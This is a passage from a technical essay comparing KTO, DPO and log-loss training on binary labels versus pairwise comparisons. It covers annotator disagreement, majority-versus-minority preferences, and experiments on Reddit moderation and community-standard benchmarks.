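This loss is smallest when σ(s) = a, so a model trained with log loss learns the approval share. In version 1, A settles at a score of 0.41, which corresponds to 60% approval, while B and C settle at −0.41, or 40%. In version 2, all ten annotators accept B, so its score keeps rising and it ranks first. The two versions differ only in the threshold the six annotators used for accepting an item.

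Version 1 also shows a risk of using the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to. B fits that description in version 2, but in version 1 six of the ten annotators consider it unacceptable. The comparisons are identical in both versions, so a developer who has only comparisons can't tell whether the winner is such a compromise or a reply that most members would reject.

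Splitting each comparison into a "desirable" label for the winner and an "undesirable" label for the loser doesn't solve this, because a reply's share of "desirable" labels is then its win rate. A model trained on these labels with log loss therefore learns the Borda count again.

In practice, models learn the split among annotators only roughly. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model trained on comparisons that were usually judged by one annotator each. For 150 pairs of replies, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer but only 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then changed the loss to favour a larger score gap on pairs where ten judgements sampled from a language model agreed, which raised the correlation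 for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63. These correlations are rough because the estimates were three people's guesses about public opinion.

BCO, which applies log loss to a language model, has an optional reweighting step that changes what it learns. Jung and colleagues worried that a chatbot that writes well but codes badly would get most of its approvals on writing prompts and most of its rejections on coding prompts. They therefore weight each rejected example by how common its prompt is among approved examples relative to rejected ones. If the weights are accurate, approvals and rejections have equal total weight for every prompt, and a response counts as good when its approval share is above the average for that prompt.

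For the support forum post, the average approval share is 47% in version 1 and 67% in version 2. Reply A has 60% approval in both, so it counts as good in version 1 and bad in version 2. The step makes sense for finding the better replies to each prompt, but it removes information useful for learning a community standard, because some posts attract mostly acceptable replies and others mostly unacceptable ones.

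### A divided pair under DPO and KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compare how DPO and KTO handle a prompt with two possible replies. A share p of annotators, more than half, prefer reply yₐ, and the rest prefer y_b. In its current wording, their Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which the best model according to DPO assigns a higher probability to y_b, the minority's choice:

p^(1/β) × π_ref(yₐ|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(y_b|x)

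The theorem adds that when λ_D and λ_U are equal, the KTO update makes yₐ more likely relative to y_b.

The condition comes from the minimum of the DPO loss, where

π(yₐ|x) / π(y_b|x) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(yₐ|x) / π_ref(y_b|x)

With β at 0.1 and a 60–40 split, training multiplies the majority reply's probability relative to the minority reply's by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The minority reply therefore stays more likely only if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as likely as the majority reply. With a 51–49 split, that threshold falls to about 1.5. A larger β also lowers it. At β = 0.5, the threshold for a 60–40 split is 2.25.

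An average difference of about 4% per token compounds to a 58-fold difference over 100 tokens, so a short, conventional reply could easily start that far ahead of a longer one.

DPO still gives the majority's reply the higher implicit reward, and the ratio of its probability to the other reply's is higher than in the reference model. The other reply remains more common because the reference model's tendency to produce it outweighs the narrow majority, which is an intended effect of penalizing drift from the reference model. Developers who want the majority's reply to be more common could lower β or start from a reference model that already produces both kinds of reply.

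The theorem's claim about KTO is also limited to the direction of an update and doesn't cover how long the majority's reply takes to overtake the other. The proof splits comparisons into labels, which guarantees that the two replies' approval shares add up to 100%, but shares from real labels may not.

### KTO's approval cut-off

The algebra in that proof leads to a more general rule for binary labels. Hold the reference point z₀ fixed, let each item's reward vary freely, and write u for β(r − z₀). An annotator who approves of the item contributes λ_D[1 − σ(u)] to the loss. One who disapproves contributes λ_U σ(u), because 1 − σ(−u) equals σ(u). If a share a approve, the average loss is

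aλ_D + [(1 − a)λ_U − aλ_D] × σ(u)

Training can change only σ(u). If the number in square brackets is negative, raising the item's reward always lowers the loss. If it is positive, lowering the reward does. KTO therefore pushes an item up when

a > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

and down when a is below that cut-off.

With equal weights, the cut-off is one half. In version 1, KTO raises the probability of A and lowers the probability of B and C. In version 2, it raises the probability of A and B.

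Under log loss, an item's prediction settles at its approval share. Under this loss it never settles, so the scores of items with 51% and 99% approval move toward the same value. An and colleagues found the same behaviour in pairwise losses that level off. Unless a penalty limits the scores, they grow without bound in the majority's direction.

Real training stops long before that, and how fast an item rises still depends on its approval share. From the same starting point, the push on an item is proportional to aλ_D − (1 − a)λ_U, which in version 2 is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so B initially rises five times as fast. A model trained briefly with KTO might therefore preserve some of the difference between a narrow majority and a consensus.

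Weighting the classes when they are unequal in size moves the cut-off. The table uses the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, in which the total weight on desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on undesirable ones.

| Data | λ_D | λ_U | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 95% desirable, ratio of 1.5 | 1 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 95% desirable, ratio of 1 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
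| 1 desirable per 10 undesirable, ratio of 1 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 desirable per 10 undesirable, ratio of 1.5 | 15 | 1 | 6% |

When KTO's weights give acceptable and unacceptable labels equal total weight, it pushes down any reply whose approval share is below the average in the data. In a forum where 95% of comments are acceptable, it would push down replies that nine in ten members accept.

Most comments in a moderation log have only one label, so their approval shares are unknown, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of comments that the model can't tell apart. If moderators leave up 90% of mildly sarcastic comments and 95% of comments overall, training with the balanced weights will teach the model to avoid mild sarcasm.

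Whether this is a mistake depends on where the imbalance came from. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33. The weight made up for the missing examples and put the cut-off at about 43% of the original labels. In a forum's complete records, by contrast, the imbalance reflects what members accept, so correcting for it changes the standard. Training with equal weights on a balanced sample has the same effect, putting the cut-off at 95% if 95% of comments survive.

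A developer can instead choose the cut-off first. For data in the forum's natural proportions, a cut-off of c requires

λ_U / λ_D = c / (1 − c)

To encourage only the kinds of reply that at least 80% of members accept, λ_U should be four times λ_D. A model trained with log loss is more flexible, because the developer can correct its predictions for the class weights and then choose any cut-off without retraining.

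The derivation predicts whether training raises or lowers a reply's probability, but not its final value, because in a real language model the probabilities of all replies to a prompt add up to 1, the probabilities of similar replies move together, and z₀ changes during training. A developer could test the prediction by training two models on the same labels with different weights, then comparing the probabilities they give to replies whose approval share lies between the two cut-offs.

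### What anonymous comparisons can't show

Comparison datasets often don't record which annotator made each judgement. Suppose 60% of a forum's members prefer reply A to B, and 40% prefer B to A. If everyone's preference is equally strong, A has the higher average reward. If the 40% care three times as much as the 60%, B does, but the comparisons are the same in both cases.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank replies by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, when there are at least two replies and two types of annotator. Earlier proofs, including one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, covered narrower cases.

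Anonymous comparisons don't show how far people differ, because an even split could come from members who have no preference and choose at random or from two camps with strong opposite views. Shirali and colleagues show that no method that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently estimate this variation. Linking just two judgements by the same person makes the estimate possible, for the same reason that repeat labels can separate guesses from settled views. The linked answers can be to different questions. The researchers train a model on them, use it to predict how often the same answer would recur, and correct the DPO loss accordingly.

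Full rankings also show which judgements came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying the types of annotator in a population requires rankings of three or more replies, not just anonymous pairs. If every pair among three replies splits 50–50, half the members may rank them in one order and half in the reverse order, or all six orders may be equally common. The pairwise totals are enough in the support forum example, where everyone prefers B to C. If each annotator ranks consistently, only the example's two rankings, in a 60–40 split, can produce those totals.

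Even when annotators are identified, a method may have to discard their disagreements. Shirali and colleagues also consider an ideal dataset in which one person of every type judges every pair. A modified DPO loss can learn the average reward from these data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best model must discard every disagreement. In the support forum, the modified loss would keep only the comparisons of B with C and learn nothing about A. They avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that people sometimes choose the reply they like less, so every pair eventually produces some unanimous votes.

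The researchers tried the loss on chatbot replies with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained model's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. This avoided the method's main cost, which is paying real annotators for votes that are discarded when they disagree.

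Asking someone the same question repeatedly can, in theory, show how strong their preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that people choose less consistently when they care less, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. They prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the ranking must detect. Their most efficient method needs only a constant number on average. Simply averaging each person's estimated preference can require a number proportional to 1/Δ², because estimates from a few answers are biased.

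Few projects collect even that much from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three each on average. The theory also treats each repeat as an independent choice, but people remember their answers. Someone with a mild but settled preference would give the same answer every time and appear to have a strong one.

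*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses how long people take to choose, since quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences. On a support forum, the developer would first have to adjust for the length of the replies, because longer ones take more time to read. Asking members directly whether each reply is acceptable is simpler, but it doesn't measure how much they care.

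### When to follow the majority

Following the majority works best when the stakes are low and similar for everyone. If 60% of a film forum's members prefer short replies, the other 40% lose little when a chatbot keeps its replies short. Following the majority is harder to defend when a minority has much more to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. A model trained on everyone's comparisons would mention the grants less often, so most users would have slightly less to read, but some students would miss information they need.

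The support forum could have the same problem. A chatbot that follows the six would offer sympathy and no advice, even to someone who urgently needs a doctor. The forum could make an exception for emergencies regardless of the vote, because the four may be right about those posts even if the six are right about the rest.

Giving more weight to strong feelings has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and members would soon learn to exaggerate. Shirali and colleagues use the average reward as their goal but regard the choice as a social and political question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the majority, as KTO does, conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that widespread use of KTO could make people's preferences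 more alike.

A community can choose what share of its members must agree before a comment is removed or a chatbot reply is allowed, and that share need not be 50%. A forum that values open discussion might remove a comment only if at least 80% of members find it unacceptable. A forum for people in crisis might want its chatbot to write only replies that 90% of members accept. Log loss suits these policies because a model trained with it estimates the share of members who agree, and the community can then set the cut-off.

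All these methods give every judgement equal weight, so if a tenth of the annotators supply half the judgements, they have half the influence on the result. A developer who wants each annotator to count equally can divide the weight of each judgement by the number of judgements its annotator supplied. This requires a record of which annotator made each judgement, though an ID number is enough.

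## Experiments that compare the two kinds of data

Experiments can show how well real models learn from limited data, while theory describes what each training method learns from unlimited data. But the best-known experiments collected one kind of judgement and converted it into the other, so they are better evidence about training methods than about whether a project should ask people for labels or comparisons.

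### The original KTO experiments

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They combined three preference datasets, including SHP, and trained models with DPO on the pairs and with KTO on the same pairs split into individually labelled replies. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's reply was better than one from the dataset, considering helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

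KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size when the models had first been trained to imitate the preferred replies. This is weak evidence for models of up to 7 billion parameters, because preference training added almost nothing to imitation at those sizes, so the two methods would have scored about the same whatever data they used.

Without the imitation step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The four Pythia models showed no significant difference. Skipping the step also made DPO's replies much longer, and some included made-up follow-up questions from the user. DPO's developers recommend imitation first, so this shows that skipping it harms KTO less than DPO, but not that labels are better data.

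The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations with a chatbot. The table shows how often the trained model's reply beat the one in the dataset.

| Training | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| KTO, all replies | 65.2% | 72.9% |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 63.1% | Not reported |

KTO's lead over DPO was statistically significant when people judged, with 214 comparisons for each model, but not when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements only 66% to 69% of the time, which is a reason for caution about the many results judged by a language model.

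KTO did about as well as DPO even when keeping only one reply per prompt removed 72% of its data. Its lead of three percentage points is too small to show that it is better, but matching DPO with so much less data is evidence in its favour.

### Was it the labels or the loss?

Another experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues helps separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with different loss functions on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from a language model's ratings.

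| Training | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Win rate on instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO's labels with log loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

KTO improved the maths score by 13.5 points over DPO. But when the researchers kept the labels and replaced KTO's levelling-off curve with log loss, which DPO also uses, nearly all of the advantage disappeared. The gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of the loss and not from the labels. (KTO wasn't better at everything. On a test of question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2 and DPO 36.5.)

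A cruder method, which gave every preferred reply a reward of +1 and every rejected reply a reward of −1, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest Llama. This also suggests that, with these datasets, ignoring which replies were paired hurts performance only a little.

That finding is useful to a developer who already has comparisons, but it doesn't show what would have happened if annotators had labelled each reply separately. These experiments also have no separate results for replies that people disagreed about, and maths problems have no community standard.

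### Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better with KTO than with DPO trained on the full set of pairs. Most of the undesirable replies no longer had a preferred counterpart, so the result is further evidence that KTO can learn from unpaired data.

A moderation log usually has too few undesirable examples. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. They reduced the number of desirable and undesirable examples in turn and found that the model benefited more from the desirable ones.

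This result may not apply to a forum with few removals, because the experiment measured how often a language model preferred the trained model's replies over the original model's. A chatbot's replies could become more appealing on average and still break a rule that it could have learned only from a handful of removals.

With the full training sets, the model trained by the adapted method won 65.9% of comparisons with the original model on one dataset and 62.3% on another. The experiment extends KTO to a different type of model, but it compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't test whether labels or pairs are better.

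Jung and colleagues came closer to comparing the two kinds of data in their HelpSteer2 experiment, because they labelled each reply by its own rating. But the possible mistake in KTO's weights makes the results hard to use.

### Toxicity detectors trained both ways

KTO did much worse in an experiment on content moderation. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, trained language models to put social media posts into categories and explain their decisions. They used three tasks:

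- HateXplain: posts that are hateful, offensive or normal.
- Latent Hate: posts with explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate.
- Implicit Hate: six kinds of indirect hate, such as irony and stereotypes.

The researchers first trained a model on a small number of posts with explanations. They then had it write an explanation for each post's correct category and one for each wrong category. For DPO, they paired the correct explanation with each wrong one. For KTO, they labelled the correct explanation desirable and the others undesirable. Each post in HateXplain produced two pairs for DPO or three labels for KTO.

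The experiments used DPO with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 posts per category, but used KTO only with 256 and only on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives macro-F1 scores for DPO with 128 and 256 posts per category.

| Task | DPO, 128 posts per category | DPO, 256 posts per category | Effect of KTO, 256 posts per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.64 | Little or none |
| Latent Hate | 0.62 | 0.69 | Worse than before KTO |
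| Implicit Hate | 0.58 | 0.60 | Worse than before KTO |

DPO usually also helped when there was less data, although it made no difference to Llama on Latent Hate at 64 posts per category. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the contrast between a right and a wrong explanation teaches the model to make fine distinctions, and that separate labels don't provide enough signal. This is plausible, since the two explanations in a pair concern the same post and differ mainly in the category they defend.

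Another possible explanation is KTO's low learning rate. KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO, but its rate was 0.0000005 on all three tasks, which was 20 times lower than DPO's on HateXplain, 100 times lower on Implicit Hate and 200 times lower on Latent Hate. Nghiem and colleagues chose their settings using a validation set, so higher rates may have done worse, but the low rate could easily explain why KTO had no effect on HateXplain. It is a less obvious explanation for the tasks where KTO made results worse.

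The weights may also have been wrong. There were two undesirable explanations for each desirable one in the first two tasks and five in Implicit Hate. By the advice of KTO's developers, the desirable explanations should have had weights of 2 to 3 in the first two tasks and 5 to 7.5 in Implicit Hate. The researchers report using the default KTO loss. If they also kept the default weights of 1, the undesirable explanations had twice as much total weight as the desirable ones in the first two tasks and five times as much in Implicit Hate.

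Llama trained as an ordinary classifier on the full set of category labels, without explanations, scored 0.72 on HateXplain, 0.62 on Latent Hate and 0.67 on Implicit Hate. On HateXplain, it used about 16 times as many posts as DPO, which scored 0.64. A developer who has plenty of labels and only needs a decision may therefore do better with a plain classifier, though not on every task.

SMARTER studies a task closer to community moderation than the KTO experiments do, but it doesn't address disputed standards any better. Each post had a single correct category, which the researchers used to generate both the pairs and the labels. If six annotators called a post offensive and four called it normal, this method would treat an explanation of the minority's view as wrong, however well argued.

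### Ratings reduced to two options

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a total of 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

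The researchers trained seven language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's replies from 0 to 1. The researchers compared three versions of the rating scale:

| Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that binary feedback wastes information. This is probably right for their data, but nobody in the study gave a binary judgement. The researchers made the two-point version by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and merging the two kinds of disagreement. They also left out neutral answers, which removed the borderline cases that people with only two options would have had to put on one side or the other.

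The experiment also doesn't compare labels with pairs, because every version used DPO, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairs by preferring the reply with the higher rating. A scale with fewer points produces more ties and so fewer pairs. Suppose five replies to a prompt have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The five-point scale allows ten pairs. The three-point scale allows eight, because it merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. The two-point scale also drops the neutral reply, so it allows only four. Some of the five-point scale's advantage could therefore come from more training data. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have changed their meaning, and recommend collecting each scale separately.

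In one further test, the researchers used the ratings without pairing them. They compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that gives each reply its own reward, here based on the ratings. On a dataset that combined toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the gap to the format of the data.

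### Keeping every rating

The same study compared five ways of handling disagreement, all with the five-point scale and DPO.

| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating per reply | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings of each reply into one number, which removes the disagreement, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests a simpler reading, that letting every rating influence the result may have mattered more than keeping the disagreement in the data.

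Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage, because three raters choosing among five options often produce no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, each rating has one vote. The researchers broke such ties at random, so it isn't surprising that majority voting did little better than keeping a single rating. The average, 2.67, rounds to 3 and reflects all three ratings. Ties can't occur with two options and an odd number of annotators, so we can't infer from this result how much majority voting harms binary labels.

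The poor result for unanimous replies can be explained just as simply by their small number. If people disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 replies, only about 260 were unanimous. Testing whether disputed items are valuable in themselves would have required comparing the unanimous replies with a random sample of 260.

A large fall in toxicity also doesn't show that a model has learned what the participants think. GPT-4o-mini scored every model's replies by one standard, and two experts checked its scores on only 50 replies. A model could score well by avoiding everything that anyone might find offensive, including jokes that most participants would accept. A better measure for a community standard would be how closely a model's replies match the range of views among members.

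### Differences between groups of raters

Ratings varied somewhat with participants' backgrounds. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower for men than for women. Binns and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction among raters of Wikipedia comments. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

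Ali and colleagues tested whether such differences carry over to models by training separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies with toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those of models trained on men's ratings, less than half the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of replies scored as emotionally aware by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

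The study used GPT-4o-mini to judge emotional awareness, and its standard may have been closer to that of the liberal and White participants. The results therefore don't show that some groups' feedback makes better chatbots. Having members of each group judge the finished models would have shown whether a model trained on a group's ratings suits that group better.

Most of the disagreement also remained when participants were divided into these groups. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Members of a forum might divide more sharply over what the forum is for, as the six and the four do in the support forum example.

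### When fewer grades work better

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding the strength of people's preferences can make a ranking more accurate. Their binary data are comparisons that record only which item won, not labels marking an item as acceptable or not. Their graded data also record whether the winner was slightly or much better.

Suppose 101 people compare two replies, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. Four out of five answers are "slightly better", worth 1 point, and the rest are "far better", worth 4. The strength of an answer doesn't depend on which reply the person chose. Counting votes puts the better reply first about 98% of the time. Adding up the points does so only about 95% of the time, because the 4-point answers fall at random and a few of them can outweigh many 1-point answers.

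This advantage depends on a strong assumption in Xu and colleagues' model, that the strength of an answer is independent of the true gap between the items. Under this assumption, a person is just as likely to say "far better" about two nearly equal replies as about a kind reply and a cruel one. The grades are then pure noise, and removing them is bound to help once there are enough comparisons. If people tend to say "far better" when the gap is large, the grades contain information and the proof no longer applies.

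The researchers also tested their idea on real film ratings from MovieLens. They turned each user's ratings into comparisons between films, with and without the size of the difference, and used 70% of them to predict the rest. Ignoring the size gave more accurate predictions. But the test was to predict which film a user had rated higher, for which the majority's choice is the natural answer. The researchers also made the binary data by collapsing ratings, as in Ali and colleagues' study.

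The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ali and colleagues reduced ratings of single replies, which created ties and removed pairs, whereas Xu and colleagues reduced comparisons that had no ties, so they kept every pair.

Xu and colleagues also assume there is one true ranking. When members disagree, the strength of their preferences may matter, because a minority can care much more than the majority.

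### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have the same members of one community judge the same replies in both formats. In one session they would say whether each reply is acceptable there, and in another, several weeks apart, they would say which of two replies to the same post is better. Half would start with labels and half with comparisons, so that practice and memory affected both formats equally. Each format should get the same number of paid hours, because one kind of judgement might take longer than the other.

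The next step is to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Starting from the same language model, the researchers would train every combination in this table:

| Judgements collected | Trained on single replies | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | KTO and log loss | DPO, with pairs made from the labels |
| Comparisons | KTO and log loss, with the pairs split | DPO |

The method would explain the results if KTO did well on both kinds of data, and the data would explain them if labels did well under every loss. Each combination of loss and data type needs its own learning rate search, with equal effort spent on each. The researchers should also set KTO's weights to reflect the approval share the community wants to require, not just to balance the classes.

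Other members, who had not supplied training data, would then judge replies to new posts. They should answer both questions, since Bansal and colleagues found that a model's advantage can depend on whether its judges rate or compare replies. The results for disputed posts should appear separately, with how often each camp accepts the model's replies, because an overall average could hide that a model satisfies the six but not the four.

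Such a test would need about 1,500 independent judgements of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level. To support conclusions about disputed posts, it would need that many judgements on disputed posts alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues' human evaluation had 214 judgements per model, enough to detect only a much larger difference.

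None of the KTO, SMARTER or rating-scale experiments described here meets these conditions. Bansal and colleagues came closer in one respect by collecting the two formats separately, but their training data came from a language model, not from community members.

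## Whether binary labels capture a local standard

A model trained on a community's yes-or-no labels could score fairly well without learning anything particular to that community. Moderators everywhere remove some insults, so a model that only recognised insults would correctly predict some removals.

An offensiveness detector would also miss most of the comments that moderators remove. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits and checked a sample by hand for offensiveness. In the sample, about 28% of removed comments were offensive, as were 20% of those moderators left up. A detector trained on offensive tweets did well at finding offensive Reddit comments (macro-F1 0.79) but no better than guessing at predicting removals (0.48).

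A model that predicts removals well must therefore have learned something besides rudeness. To find out whether that is specific to the community, researchers can compare the model with one trained on many communities, test it on another community, or identify which rule a comment broke.

### Local and pooled models

A local model learns from one community's labels, and a pooled model learns from the labels of many communities. If the local model predicts its community's labels better despite having less data, that community probably has habits that the others don't share.

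Goyal and colleagues make this comparison in the VASTU benchmark, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. They label a comment "high" if its vote score is above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it is below the 70th, the same cut-offs as in the study of Reddit's hidden values. An appendix instead describes "low" as the bottom 30%, which would be much stricter. They sampled equal numbers of high and low comments.

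They report AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. Suppose a model gives three high comments scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two low comments scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The high comment has the larger score in five of the six possible pairs of one high and one low comment, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common each class is.

The table includes the same comparison for removals, from the study by Kim and colleagues.

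| Prediction | Model | Pooled | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly upvoted | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Highly upvoted | BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Highly upvoted | ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Removed | BERT | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When predicting votes, local models have the largest advantage with logistic regression, which gives each feature of a comment a single weight. Supportive language was the strongest predictor of a high score in the advice subreddits, but was weakly associated with a lower score in the gaming subreddits. A pooled logistic regression has to use one weight for both. A larger model can often infer the subreddit from the comment, since a question about tax deductions probably comes from r/personalfinance, and adjust its prediction to match. A small gap between local and pooled models is therefore weak evidence that communities share a standard.

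The gap for removals is much wider, but the study's design may have exaggerated it. Kim and colleagues trained the pooled model on 60 subreddits and tested it on 97, so at least 37 were new to it. All the surviving comments came from October and November 2016, while the removed ones covered about ten months. A local model could therefore have learned to treat mentions of a game released in February as a sign of removal. Game titles got unusually high removal scores in r/Games, although Kim and colleagues read some of the comments and concluded that moderators were removing criticism of game companies.

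VASTU leaves out removed comments, so it is a better measure of a community's tastes than of what the community allows.

### Training compared with prompting

The best results in VASTU, 0.74, came from supervised encoders, which are models such as BERT that convert text into numbers for a classifier. Small language models scored 0.64 to 0.71 after training on the labels, and larger ones given only a prompt scored at most 0.62. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn a community's preferences from its data.

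They are probably right, but the comparison between encoders and prompted models is uneven because the encoders gave probabilities, while the language models answered only "high" or "low". If the researchers calculated AUROC from those answers, all comments with the same answer were tied. Under a standard assumption about how scores are distributed, an encoder with an AUROC of 0.74 would fall to about 0.68 if it too could give only two answers. The small language models also answered only "high" or "low", so their lead over the prompted models is better evidence for training.

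The prompt may also have discouraged the answer "high". It asked whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes, but half of the test comments were. With a basic prompt, the language models missed more than 80% of the high comments. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the models' generic idea of quality, and found that GPT-4o sometimes rejected short jokes and casual swearing that members had liked. But a model that expected only 5% of comments to qualify would also have answered "high" very rarely. Telling the models that half of the comments were high would help to distinguish these explanations. The prompted models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, were also well behind the leading ones by late 2026.

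### Moving a model to another community

A model that works as well in a new community as in the one it was trained on has probably learned something general. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 48 English-language subreddits, then tested it on translated comments from subreddits in three other languages. Its AUC was 0.67 in English, 0.71 in German, 0.72 in French and 0.64 in Spanish. AUC fell only in Spanish, and only slightly, so the model seems to have learned mostly shared norms. The French figure is rough because moderators had removed only a little over 100 of the French comments.

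Agreement between classifiers from different communities can be misleading, though. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lists kinds of comment that at least 85 of 100 subreddits' classifiers would remove. One kind is political views about Donald Trump, but moderators removed support for him in some subreddits and criticism of him in others. Two classifiers that had only learned to flag his name would agree even if their communities had opposite standards.

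The most informative version of this test would run every local model on every community. A model that has learned a local standard should do better on its own community than models trained elsewhere, and should do worse on other communities than on its own. Small communities may still benefit from sharing some training data. When Ye and colleagues combined training data from r/judaism and r/islam, one model's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but the test comments also changed, and another model's results were erratic.

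### Naming the broken rule

A model can predict a removal correctly for the wrong reason. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits, each paired with a compliant comment from the same discussion. The model receives the subreddit's rules and a comment, then outputs either the rule that the comment broke or "No rules broken".

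GPT-5.2 chose correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "No rules broken". Its accuracy was 69% for civility rules and 63% for self-promotion, but only 44% for relevance and 43% for low-effort comments. We would expect these results from a model that identifies generally bad behaviour well but applies local rules poorly. For example, during an argument about a hotel on r/santamonica, one commenter told another, "You must work for Dell". The moderator cited the subreddit's rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the general rule about respect.

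The comparison with 50% understates the model's ability, because always answering "No rules broken" never catches a violation. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), GPT-5.2, when it read only the comment, named the right rule for 41% of violations, compared with about 12% for random guessing. But it also flagged 31% of the compliant comments. In a forum where 5% of comments break a rule, these rates would produce about 290 false alarms and 20 violations matched to the right rule per thousand comments.

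Training on labels that name the rule a comment broke can help. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 111 removed comments from a subreddit about stocks, with F1 scores of 0.81 for incivility, 0.77 for missing context and 0.62 for spam. They had kept the comments on which annotators agreed most, so a full moderation log would be harder to classify. *Asking for It* extends the idea to many communities, using models that read all of a community's rules and pick the one that best applies. It trains them on data from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums.

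### Adding past decisions

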